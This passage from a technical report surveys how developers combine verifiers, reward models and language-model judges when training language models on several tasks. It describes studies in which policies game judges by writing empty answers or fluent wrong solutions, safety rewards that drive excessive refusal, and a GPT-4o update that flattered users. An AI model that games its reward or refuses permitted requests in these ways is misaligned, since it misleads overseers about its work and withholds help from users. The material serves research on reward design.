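| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The general preference signal improved performance in mathematics, code and chat, but slightly reduced the model's ability to follow precise instructions. Reinforcement learning then raised scores on the two instruction-following tests by 12.3 and 13.3 points. A verifier can check a word limit directly, whereas a larger model doesn't always keep to one better than a small model does. The stages also differ in algorithm, prompts and length, so the verifiers may not account for all of the improvement.

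Of the 17 scores Ai2 reports for this model, 13 rose during reinforcement learning and 4 fell. In mathematics, AIME 2025 rose by 1.9 points and AIME 2024 fell by 3.0. These scores show little sign of the severe interference seen in some smaller experiments, although comparing the model with single-task specialists would be a stricter test.

More surprisingly, the safety score rose by three points during reinforcement learning, although safety was not one of the four domains. Safety prompts had made up about 4% of the earlier fine-tuning examples and 6% of the preference pairs. Better instruction following or more careful reasoning may have helped the model apply what it had learned from them. But this result doesn't establish that a safety reward is unnecessary, particularly for a policy that also trains on a reward for pleasing users.

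Ai2 trained the 32-billion-parameter version for 750 steps, then continued to 2,300 steps for a later release, Olmo 3.1. Performance was still improving when Ai2 ran out of compute and stopped. DeepSeek limited its preference rewards to 400 steps. The two runs are too different for a direct comparison, but a mixture dominated by verifiers should allow longer training, since a policy has fewer ways to exploit a unit test than to exploit a reward model.

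### Keeping five tasks in proportion

Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, trained a 15-billion-parameter model at the software company ServiceNow using only public data. Every task had a verifier, and all five trained together:

| Task | Prompts | Target share | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 129,000 | 40% | Final answer matches exactly |
| Code | 24,000 | 25% | Program passes the tests |
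| Logic puzzles | 12,000 | 15% | Checker written for each type of puzzle |
| Instruction following | 95,000 | 10% | Share of requirements met |
| Function calling | 4,000 | 10% | Correct function and valid arguments |

The developers chose each task's target share of the training data by training on several mixtures and comparing the results on held-out problems. Those shares are hard to maintain because training runs *asynchronously*, with the system generating new responses while it trains on finished ones. A short function call finishes well before a long program that still has to run its tests, so fast tasks fill more of the training data than the developers intended.

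In the first recorded stretch of training, function calling made up 20.5% of completed responses instead of 10%, and logic puzzles made up 5.7% instead of 15%. This roughly doubled the effective weight of function calling and more than halved that of logic puzzles.

To correct this, the sampler compares each task's target share w_d with its actual share of completed responses, n_d / N:

α_d = w_d / (n_d / N), limited to the range from 0.1 to 10

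It then picks the next prompt's task with probability

p_d = w_d α_d / Σ_j w_j α_j

For function calling, α is 0.10 / 0.205, or about 0.49. For logic, it is 0.15 / 0.057, or about 2.6. If the other three tasks are close to their targets, the sampler would next choose function calling about 4% of the time and logic about 33%. These probabilities move back towards the targets as the imbalance shrinks. After 683,000 responses, the shares differed from their targets by an average of 0.027 percentage points.

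The sampler reliably controls which responses are completed, but not which ones the policy learns from. The training system discards groups in which every response earned the same reward, and hard tasks may lose more groups. Even with equal numbers of useful responses, some tasks could have much larger gradients than others, as Wu, Samanta and colleagues found. Pardinas and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a fixed sampler, and they acknowledge that their figures can't show whether better proportions led to better test scores.

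The recipe also shows how a developer can blend two rewards without using the same weights on every prompt. The second reward is a penalty P for responses that come close to the length limit:

R(x, a) = task reward + λ · P

For a correct response, λ is the share of the policy's attempts at that problem that were correct. Suppose a correct response has a length penalty of −0.5. If every attempt succeeded, the response's reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If only a quarter succeeded, the reward is 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. The policy can therefore write at length on hard problems but learns to be brief on easy ones. Incorrect responses always get the full penalty.

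The trained model scored higher than the starting model on tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code, and its output was 30–50% shorter. The starting model had not been through reinforcement learning before, so these gains are easier to attribute to this recipe. However, the recipe can do without reward models because its five tasks don't include chat or safety, which need them most.

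### Specialists first, one model later

Other developers, including the Chinese company Zhipu AI with GLM-4.5 and Xiaomi with MiMo-V2-Flash, train specialists and then combine them. Pardinas and colleagues instead group GLM-4.5 with Nemotron-Cascade, as models trained on one domain after another. Both descriptions can be correct, since a specialist may go through several stages before its developers merge it with others.

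*IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent and much smaller model, with 654 million parameters, from the robotics team at the carmaker Xpeng. It is meant to run inside vehicles and robots. The team distilled several specialist teachers into it on-policy and also used verifiable rewards during that stage.

With this approach, developers don't have to balance verifier scores against reward-model scores in a single training run. A student that learns from its teachers' probabilities gets the same kind of signal on every task, whatever rewards the teachers were trained on. Developers can also replace one specialist without retraining the others.

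Yang and colleagues chose distillation partly because they think compact models are especially prone to interference between domains. This is plausible, since tasks in a small model have fewer parameters to share, but the experiments on interference showed no clear link with model size. IronLLM performs about as well as some larger models, but its architecture and training data are also new, so its performance is only weak evidence about the effect of distillation.

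### The recipes side by side

The table summarises how the main recipes score responses. "Joint" means that one model trains on the tasks together.

| Model | Date | Tasks | Reward source | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2024 | Chat, code, reasoning, tools, languages | One reward model, plus checks for code, math and language | Joint, with rejection sampling and DPO |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Code, math, writing, role-playing, questions | Rules for checkable answers, one reward model for the rest | Joint |
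| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Reasoning, helpfulness, safety | Rules for reasoning, one reward model each for helpfulness and safety | Reasoning first, then joint |
| Qwen3 | 2025 | More than 20 | Rules, a judge with reference answers, one kind of preference reward model | Reasoning first, then joint; smaller models distilled |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 2025 | 16 sub-topics | More than 30 scoring services | Joint general stage |
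| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Math, code, instructions, chat | Verifiers and a language-model judge | Joint |
| Apriel-Reasoner | 2026 | Math, code, logic, instructions, function calls | One verifier per task | Joint |
| IronLLM | 2026 | Several domains | Specialist teachers and verifiable rewards | Separate, then distilled |

All the recipes since DeepSeek-V3 use rules or verifiers for at least some tasks. They differ much more on the remaining tasks. DeepSeek-R1 uses two trained reward models, Qwen3 adds a judge with reference answers, and Olmo 3 relies on a judge. Only Hunyuan-A13B comes close to having one learned scorer per task. Developers' choices are therefore better evidence for adding verifiers than for splitting a general reward model into specialists.

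Developers also chose verifiers less independently than the number of models suggests. DeepSeek-R1 builds directly on DeepSeek-V3's pipeline, and Olmo 3 and Qwen3 both use GRPO, which came from DeepSeek. Developers who adopt a successful recipe tend to adopt its rewards too, without first testing the alternatives.

### What the reports leave out

A technical report usually describes only the recipe its developers chose for release. Measuring what routing contributed would require training the same model again with a pooled reward, which is expensive and doesn't improve the product. Scores from before and after a stage are the next best evidence, but a stage changes the prompts, the rewards and the amount of training at once. DeepSeek's test of its language reward is more informative because it removed a single term, though it used a much smaller model than DeepSeek-R1.

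Many reports also omit details that another developer would need. Alibaba explains the three kinds of reward in Qwen3's general stage, but not which kind each of the 20-odd tasks used or how many prompts each task had. Pardinas and colleagues complain that developers of open models often release the weights but not the mixture of domains. An outsider can't tell whether such a model did well because of its reward design or a carefully balanced mixture.

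OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose even less about the rewards behind their leading models. OpenAI's account of the update that made GPT-4o flatter users is unusually specific, but it doesn't give the weights of the signals the update combined. The public recipes therefore come mostly from developers of open models, many of them in China. Laboratories that keep their methods private may use far more or far fewer judges.

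## How judges are exploited, and what it takes to run many of them

Coding scores collapsed when Meta removed the judges from CGPO, which shows that judges can stop a policy from exploiting a reward model. But judges also make mistakes, and a policy may learn to produce responses that they wrongly accept. A developer who adds judges has to check each one for mistakes, as well as pay to build and run it.

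### Which mistakes a policy learns to exploit

Some language-model judges accept answers with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a bare claim to be correct, even when the judges are given the right answer for comparison. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether a developer can predict which of these errors a policy will exploit. They audited seven judges on 14 kinds of empty answer, then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with GRPO, using a judge's verdict as the only reward.

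A policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes produces it, so their prediction combines two rates:

exposure = responses per step × share that contain the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a policy writes 256 responses per step. If 4% of them have flaw A and the judge accepts 15% of these, the policy is rewarded for flaw A about 1.5 times per step. If 0.3% have flaw B and the judge accepts 90% of these, it is rewarded for flaw B about 0.7 times per step. The policy should learn A first, although the judge is much worse at spotting B.

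The original policy almost never gave such answers (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues added each kind to its fine-tuning data at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was the one the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

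A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. The policy exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited another with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. Ordinary answers include almost no empty ones, so testing on them can't reveal whether a judge accepts empty answers. Choosing a recent model as the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone punctuation mark as the correct answer to 84.7% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B never did.

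All the exploits appeared on hard problems. If a judge accepts 20% of the responses in a group, each accepted response gets a GRPO advantage of about 1.9, compared with 0.7 if it accepts 64%. Wrongly accepting a response therefore changes the policy most on problems the policy usually fails. Blocking an exploit with a rule gave little protection. In two runs where Lyu and colleagues blocked the original exploit, another appeared only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had.

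These results are good evidence of which exploit comes first when a policy already produces several. They are weaker evidence of how often exploitation happens in practice, since the policy exploited nothing within 300 steps without the added examples. A larger policy might also exploit flaws outside the 14 kinds.

### Stronger judges and wider gaps

Judges that see no reference answer can also accept ordinary mistakes. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, in 12 pairings with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

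The table shows six judges paired with the smaller policy. "Judge's ability" is the chance, before training, that the judge scores a right solution above a wrong one. "Depth of exploitation" is the rise in the share of wrong solutions the judge accepts, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Judge's ability | Policy's accuracy, before and after | Answers accepted, before and after | Depth of exploitation |
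|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |

With the weakest judges, the policy almost stopped solving problems while the judge accepted everything. Across all 12 pairings, the depth of exploitation correlated at −0.69 with the judge's ability (95% confidence interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap between judge and policy, though the second correlation could easily be due to chance. A planned comparison also counts against the gap, because the 3B judge was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge was of the 1.5B policy, yet exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 faster in the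 first pairing, after about 26 steps rather than 90. Twelve pairings are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the gap.

The accepted errors were mostly fluent but wrong solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Policies often make ordinary mistakes like this, so a standard accuracy test includes them, which probably explains why accuracy was informative here but not for Lyu and colleagues.

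No pairing raised accuracy by more than four points at any stage of training. When Wang instead used a verifier to reward correct final answers, the larger policy did better, gaining 5.4 points. The smaller policy made no clear gain with either reward. The study covered only small models, one task and judges that answered without reasoning first. An AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ran all the computations and drafted the paper under Wang's direction, so an independent replication would be useful.

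### Safety rewards that favor refusal

A crude safety reward can teach a policy to refuse too much. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Their simplest reward scored only the form of the response and strongly favored refusal. The second also looked for keywords from a reference answer, and the third for signs that the response used the image. A much larger model then judged how many responses were reward hacking:

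| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Plus keywords from the answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Plus keywords about the image | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Hacking was more common on ambiguous prompts, reaching 48.1% for the smallest model with the simplest reward. The third reward did worse than the second at every size, because a policy can name objects in an image without using them to answer. Adding a check can therefore make a reward worse if the check is easy to satisfy. On questions about charts, where a language model checked the policy's use of the image, the extra check reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. But the task was also different, so the better judge may not fully explain the different result.

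Yao and colleagues also ran a stress test that gave 5 points for one fixed refusal and −1 for any other response. In the worst runs, the policy ended up giving almost nothing but that refusal. Because the test directly rewarded this behavior, it is not evidence that an ordinary safety reward would cause it. The hacking rate did depend on the algorithm. It was 48–53% with GRPO and 67–68% with RLOO, which scores each response against the average of the others in its group.

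### Judges that share blind spots

Requiring a response to pass several judges helps most when the judges make different mistakes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that gives the probability that a response is harmful. On a human-labeled test set, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of those 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about 3.

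Human annotators labeled ten responses from late in training as harmful after Jev had confidently passed them. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, caught at most one of them. However, the two annotators never both labeled such a response harmful, so many of these cases may be borderline.

How a developer turns the judge's output into a reward also matters. Lee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using either Jev's probability that a response was safe or a 0-or-1 verdict derived from that probability as the reward. With the verdict, 92% of the groups of responses to harmful prompts had identical rewards within the group, compared with 70–75% with the probability. Those groups gave GRPO no training signal. The share of responses that Jev confidently passed but a separate classifier labeled harmful rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs with the verdict. It fell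 in all 11 runs with the probability, some of which trained a second policy.

CGPO's judges also give yes-or-no verdicts, but its reward model still ranks the responses that pass, so ties should be less common. CGPO could reduce ties further by multiplying the reward by the judge's probability instead of setting it to zero, though a dangerous response would then keep part of its reward.

### When a judge rejects a good response

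Under a hard constraint, a single wrong rejection removes the whole reward, and adding judges makes this more likely. If each judge wrongly rejects 5% of good responses, independently of the others, three judges together reject 14% of them and seven reject 30%.

When a judge wrongly rejects a response, the harm depends on which optimizer CGPO uses. CRPG and CODPO can make the response less likely, while CRRAFT usually just wastes the sample.

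A judge's false alarms mostly slow training if they affect all good responses equally, but they distort it if the judge rejects one kind of good response more often than another. Suppose responses in two equally good styles earn 0.7 when accepted and 0 when rejected, and the judge wrongly rejects 5% of responses in one style and 40% in the other. Their average rewards are then 0.67 and 0.42, so the policy will drift towards the first style.

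Meta's mathematics judge is an extreme case, since it rejects every correct answer that is in the wrong format, but this does little harm because the prompts specify the format. The false-refusal judge is riskier because its only input is the response, so it can detect a refusal but not whether the refusal was justified. If a dangerous request ends up among the chat prompts by mistake, a correct refusal gets a score of zero.

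The experiments with Jev show how a judge's false alarms can affect a policy. In one setup, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge responses to harmful prompts whenever Jev was uncertain. In a sample of these cases, GPT-4o mini caught 7 of 9 harmful responses but also flagged 58.1% of the harmless ones. Llama policies trained this way refused 50% and 39% of the harmless prompts in a difficult test, compared with 26% and 16% when Jev scored every response.

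### Whether the damage stays in one task

When rewards are routed, a weak judge should hurt performance on its own task first. Lee and colleagues used Jev to score responses to harmful prompts for harm and responses to all other prompts only for refusal. Llama policies trained this way refused fewer harmless requests than the original model, but another language model preferred their answers to the original model's only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a helpfulness score on the ordinary prompts raised these figures to 59% and 53%.

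A policy can earn reward by exploiting a flaw in a pooled reward model on any prompt, but it can exploit a routed judge's flaw only on that judge's task. Because the tasks share parameters, though, a habit learned on one can appear in another, as may have happened when Meta's assistant learned to say "bye".

The exposure formula suggests how one exploit could lead to another. Suppose a chat judge would accept a certain empty answer 60% of the time, but the policy never writes it in chat. If training with a weak mathematics judge leads the policy to write it, and it then appears in 2% of 256 chat responses, its exposure in chat rises from zero to 3.1. This is above 1.92, the lowest exposure at which an exploit took hold in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. They trained on only one task at a time, so this remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to train on two tasks together and weaken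 only one judge.

### What Meta had to build

Xu and colleagues count three reward models and seven constraints for CGPO's five tasks. The table lists what they needed for each scorer except a style check, which they don't describe.

| Scorer | Parameters | Data or preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward model | 70 billion | About 800,000 preference pairs, mostly public |
| Engagement reward model | Not given | About 112,000 synthetic pairs, ranked by a model trained on a million user reactions |
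| Safety reward model | 8 billion | 244,232 pairs ranked by annotators |
| False-refusal judge | 8 billion | Responses labeled as refusals or not |
| Factuality judge | 70 billion | No training, but a reference answer for each question |
| Safety judge | 8 billion | An existing classifier and written guidelines |
| Mathematics judge | Rules | 112,440 problems with known answers |
| Coding judge | Rules | 7,070 problems with unit tests |
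| Instruction judge | Rules | 11,668 prompts with requirements a program can check |

Meta trained the separate reward models on the same preference pairs as the pooled model for its PPO baseline, so splitting the reward model required no extra preference data. The added work comes from covering more tasks. Public datasets supplied most of the helpfulness pairs and all the mathematics and coding problems, but the safety data took several rounds of annotation, and annotators rewrote a response when neither option met the guidelines. A developer in a field without public problem sets would also have to write the reference answers.

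Synthetic data takes work too. Meta generated 30,000 prompts with precise instructions and kept only the 39% for which its models produced both a response that met the requirements and one that didn't.

### Memory and running time

The five scorers of known size total 164 billion parameters, or 328 gigabytes at two bytes each. The engagement model would add 16 gigabytes if it has 8 billion parameters, or 140 if it has 70 billion. A single pooled model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes, so CGPO's scorers need 204 to 328 gigabytes more. Holding the extra parameters would take about three to five 80-gigabyte GPUs, not counting working memory.

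PPO's second network takes far more memory than CGPO's extra scorers. Training typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, so a network with 70 billion parameters would need about 1,120 gigabytes. GRPO doesn't train this second network, so CGPO's scorers do add memory compared with GRPO. Training one specialist per task would avoid loading every scorer at once, but training and merging the specialists can take more GPU hours than joint training.

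Xu and colleagues claim that CGPO is as efficient as ordinary RLHF, but they give no timings. Their language-model judges should be fairly fast, because CGPO only compares the probabilities of two possible verdicts. This takes one pass through the judge, whereas the policy needs a pass for every token it writes. Judges that reason at length before giving a verdict would take much longer. Routing also saves time, because a blended reward runs every reward model on every response.

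Other projects report the time or fees for smaller runs. Lyu and colleagues fitted the policy's training, its text generation and the judge on one 96-gigabyte GPU. A run with 76,800 responses took 4.8 hours on average, though they don't report how much of that time the judge used. Lee and colleagues paid $1.60 to $2.20 for Jev to judge the same number of responses, or about $21 to $29 per million.

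### Settings and upkeep

For each task, CGPO lets developers set a batch size, a number of responses per prompt, a KL limit and a weight. With five tasks, that makes 20 settings, and trying just one alternative for each would take 20 more training runs. Xu and colleagues write that CGPO doesn't need extensive tuning, but they tailored its settings to each task and don't publish the values. They suggest adjusting the task weights automatically in future work to reduce the tuning burden.

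Judges need new checks when either the policy or the judge changes. Lyu and colleagues measured exposure by sampling 4,000 responses from each starting policy, about 5% of the number in a training run. When a new version of Jev came out, Lee and colleagues rescored 4,324 test responses for $0.14 and found that the two versions agreed on 98.2–99.3% of them, depending on the dataset. They also recommend repeating the training test with the new version, which costs far more but can reveal problems that a fixed set of responses would miss.
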